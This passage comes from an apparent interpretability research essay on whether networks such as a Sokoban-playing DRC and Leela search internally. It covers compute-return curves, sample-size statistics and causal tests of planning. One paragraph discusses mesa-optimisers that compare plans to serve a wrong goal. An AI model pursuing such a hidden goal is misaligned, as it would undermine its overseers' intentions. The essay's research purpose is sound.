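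The tasks need to leave room for a gain. The ordinary Sokoban test levels don't, because thinking steps could help the DRC solve at most seven more out of 1,000. Levels far beyond its ability are also unsuitable. The choice of levels can also change the apparent trend during training. In Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, the benefit of thinking steps declined late in training on medium levels but stayed stable on hard ones. Someone who tested only medium levels might have concluded that the network generally needed less time to think as training went on.

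Finally, the measurement has to be precise enough. With six thinking steps, the DRC solved 6.87% of the medium levels for the first time and no longer solved 2.23%, a net gain of 4.64 percentage points. If an experimenter tries *n* levels both with and without thinking steps, the standard error of the gain is

√((0.0687 + 0.0223 − 0.0464²) / *n*) ≈ 0.30 / √*n*.

With 100 levels, this is 3 percentage points, so the real gain could easily look like chance. With 1,000 levels, it is about 0.9 points. The experimenter needs about 320 levels for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance threshold. Using different levels for the two conditions would raise this to about 1,200 per condition, because some of the difference would come from the levels themselves.

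A success rate also doesn't reflect improvements on levels that the network solves both with and without extra thinking steps. These steps raised the DRC's reward on many such levels, so measuring reward as well would make a real gain easier to detect.

An experiment can show that any gain is probably below some limit, such as two percentage points, but even a careful one cannot show that the gain is exactly zero. The experimenter should compare that limit with the gain in the control network.

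### Search as the ability to use more compute

Some people would define search by what a system can do with extra compute. Conjecture argues that a direct optimiser such as MCTS can search its tree to any depth given enough time and compute. With infinite compute, it would find the optimal solution, whereas an amortised optimiser would only reach the best answer that its training data supports. A table in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Conjecture's post, lists among the differences that direct optimisers scale by searching deeper and amortised ones by approximating their training distribution better.

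If search means the ability to use more compute in this way, a well-controlled flat return is direct evidence that a system lacks that ability. The operator of a tree search can make it stronger by letting it run longer, and it may then choose moves that nobody saw during testing. A one-pass network doesn't offer this option by itself. Someone who wants to know how far an agent's abilities could extend may care more about this difference than about how the agent chooses a particular move.

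But this definition concerns whether a system can benefit from more compute rather than how it finds its answer. A chess program that always searches exactly three plies would not count, even though it generates lines, evaluates them and picks the best. If benefiting from thousands of extra iterations were enough, the maze network that behaves much like dead-end filling would count, although it never compares complete routes.

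Capacity also depends on the system around the network. Leela's policy network combined with tree search is a much stronger player than the policy network alone. One commenter on Conjecture's post expects people to build direct optimisers on top of amortised ones. A flat curve for the network alone therefore doesn't establish a firm limit on what a larger system could do with it.

Mesa-optimisers remain a worry even if a network cannot search for longer when given more inference compute. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an internal search, but not one that can be extended. A network that compared ten plans in every pass, and always chose the one that best served the wrong goal, would meet the definition even if extra compute did not improve its performance at all.

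Conjecture's post says that a fixed-length pass without recurrence makes powerful internal search difficult, but it doesn't rule out all internal search. A commenter goes further, arguing that the supposed need for recurrence and iteration comes mostly from conventional graph search, and that feed-forward networks are varied enough that some might be direct optimisers. Saparov and colleagues' route finder supports the commenter on this point, although it handles only small graphs.

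Part of the disagreement comes from the word "search". *Searching for Search* says that we do not really know what search is, and that the range of search algorithms seems much wider than the usual examples suggest. A researcher who reports a flat return can avoid some of the confusion by saying what it is meant to show. A return curve can directly support a claim about capacity, such as that the network gains little from extra thinking steps, but a claim about mechanism, such as that the network never compares plans, needs more evidence.

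### Does search during training count?

The opposite view is that a distilled network still searches, because its training included the search. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses related language, describing AlphaGo Zero's network as having internalised the results of self-play.

However, having the results of a search is different from carrying one out. If two networks had identical weights, one from learning from a tree search and the other by chance, they would perform the same calculation in every position, but on this view only the first would be searching. A printed list of Stockfish's best moves would also count as searching. The DRC would not, because it had no search to learn from, even though researchers have found several components of a search algorithm inside it.

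If the history of training settled whether a network is searching, no experiment on the finished network could provide evidence about its mechanism. Flat returns, probes and activation patching would all be irrelevant.

The history does help explain a network's strength. A policy network that plays well in one pass may have needed millions of searches during training, so its strength does not show that search was unnecessary. Storing the results in a network may also have drawbacks that the search did not. *Learning through Internalization*, which mainly studies how models absorb written reasoning, warns that the process can unexpectedly harm a system's other abilities.

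### Does a rising return show search?

A rising return is not proof of search either, because extra compute can improve an answer in many other ways.

Averaging over more runs can improve a program's performance steeply even if the program never considers a future move. Suppose a program with some randomness judges whether a position is won, and is right 60% of the time, with independent errors across runs. The majority verdict of 11 runs is right about 75% of the time, and that of 101 runs about 98%.

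Repeated sampling can also produce a rising curve. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* reports that Brown and colleagues found a correct solution to more problems when they drew more candidates from a language model. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If a program then picks out the correct answer, this success does not show that the model searches internally.

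The same applies to a tree search that uses a simple rule to evaluate positions, such as the piece-counting program that finds the knight sacrifice at three plies. Its curve rises at that depth, but the rule itself involves no look-ahead.

The extra steps inside a network may lengthen and repair a single plan, as they could in the DRC, or apply a simple rule to more of the problem, as the maze network does when it fills in dead ends.

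*When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* found that faults in the evaluation could account for part of the apparent benefit of extra compute in a robot control system. Problems with the simulator's images had little effect on the version without planning, but compute-heavy planning was more vulnerable to them. The paper recommends checking the images before crediting any gain to the planning method.

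These possibilities weaken flat results as well as rising ones. In the earlier example, a network that did not search had only a 10% chance of gaining from extra compute. Suppose the chance is really 50%, while a searching network still gains 80% of the time:

| Chance of a gain without search | Probability of search after a gain | Probability of search after a flat result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
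| 50% | 62% | 29% |

If networks that do not search often improve with more inference compute, a flat return is less typical of them, so it is weaker evidence about whether a given network searches.

### A combined test

A return curve is more useful if the experimenter also varies the task. *Distributional signatures of computation* (2026) tries to infer how a system works from the spread of its computation times over many problems, without looking inside. Its main example is visual search, where a person or model must find a target among other items. Experimenters could apply the same idea to recurrent networks by recording how many thinking steps each puzzle needs.

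Different procedures should slow down in different ways. The table gives the steps needed to find a route, assuming that every wrong branch is as long as the correct route and that each thinking step allows one extension or one round of joining:

| Procedure | Route of 8 steps, 4 wrong branches | Route of 16 steps, 4 wrong branches | Route of 8 steps, 8 wrong branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try branches one at a time (worst case) | 40 | 80 | 72 |
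| Extend all branches together | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Extend from both ends | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Join paths end to end | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Extend only the correct route | 8 | 16 | 8 |

A real network might do several extensions per step, so how the number of steps grows with route length matters more than the exact count. If doubling the route's length adds only one step, the network is probably joining paths. But timing cannot distinguish a network that extends all the branches together from one that recognises the correct branch at once and extends only that. Both take the same time, even though only the first compares alternatives.

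The next part of the test is to change the future moves represented in the network and see whether its present move changes too. Repeating this at different compute settings would show whether extra compute affects planning. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing the DRC to follow an inferior plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. An experimenter could insert a bad plan, allow zero to ten thinking steps before the first move, and measure how often the network repairs the plan. If repairs became more common with more steps, that would show that the extra compute affected the plan, even if the success rate stayed flat.

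They also replaced the DRC's circles with the same number of thinking steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps. Waiting therefore seems to have much the same effect as circling, which is good evidence that the number of thinking steps affects the network's planning.

The hardest part is to find out whether the network compares different lines. *searching for searching for search* suggests that looking for the substeps of search might make the project more manageable. For a network choosing between two lines, A and B, an experimenter could test each substep separately:

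- Generation: the network represents future moves from both lines before it chooses.
- Evaluation: making the end of line A less attractive lowers a value associated with A, while the representation of its moves stays intact.
- Selection: lowering that value makes the network choose B, and blocking the connection between the lines removes this effect.

The experimenter should measure the moves' scores rather than their probabilities. Probabilities must add up to one, so one move's probability can shift when another's does, even if the network doesn't compare the moves. An unrelated move, C, could serve as a control, because changing the end of line A should not directly affect C's score.

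*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists similar signs for an agent that pushes boxes. The network should refine its plan over successive rounds of computation, revise routes that prove blocked or inferior, and extend several partial plans in parallel. Probes should also predict several future steps much better than a suitable baseline. Extending several plans does not by itself show that the network compares their values, so the test of evaluation would still be needed.

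The results are easiest to interpret together:

| Return to extra compute | Changing future moves changes the choice | The network compares lines | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | no | no | recognition or stored answers |
| Flat | yes | no | a fixed amount of look-ahead, or a plan without search |
| Flat | yes | yes | a search that cannot use the extra compute or does not need it |
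| Rising | no | no | averaging, a simple repeated rule, or external selection |
| Rising | yes | no | refinement of a single plan |
| Rising | yes | yes | a search that benefits from more compute |

A "no" in this table is only as reliable as the experiment behind it. For example, a probe that can give only one answer per square could miss a second line.

One-pass networks need a different version of the first part, because they have no thinking steps to add. Sandmann and colleagues show how to measure the effect of less computation instead, by applying the logit lens to Leela's network and reading off a probability for every move after each layer. An experimenter could record the layer at which the winning move first becomes the most probable. This is a better measure than the final output, because later layers sometimes discard the winning move.

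Networks of all kinds can improve from layer to layer, so a rising curve would not be enough. It would be more useful to compare short and long winning lines whose tactics were equally common in training. If longer lines consistently needed later layers, and changing how the middle layers represent a future move delayed or removed the winning move, a calculation within the pass would explain the results better than recognition alone. The experiments on rival lines would still be needed to show whether that calculation was a search.
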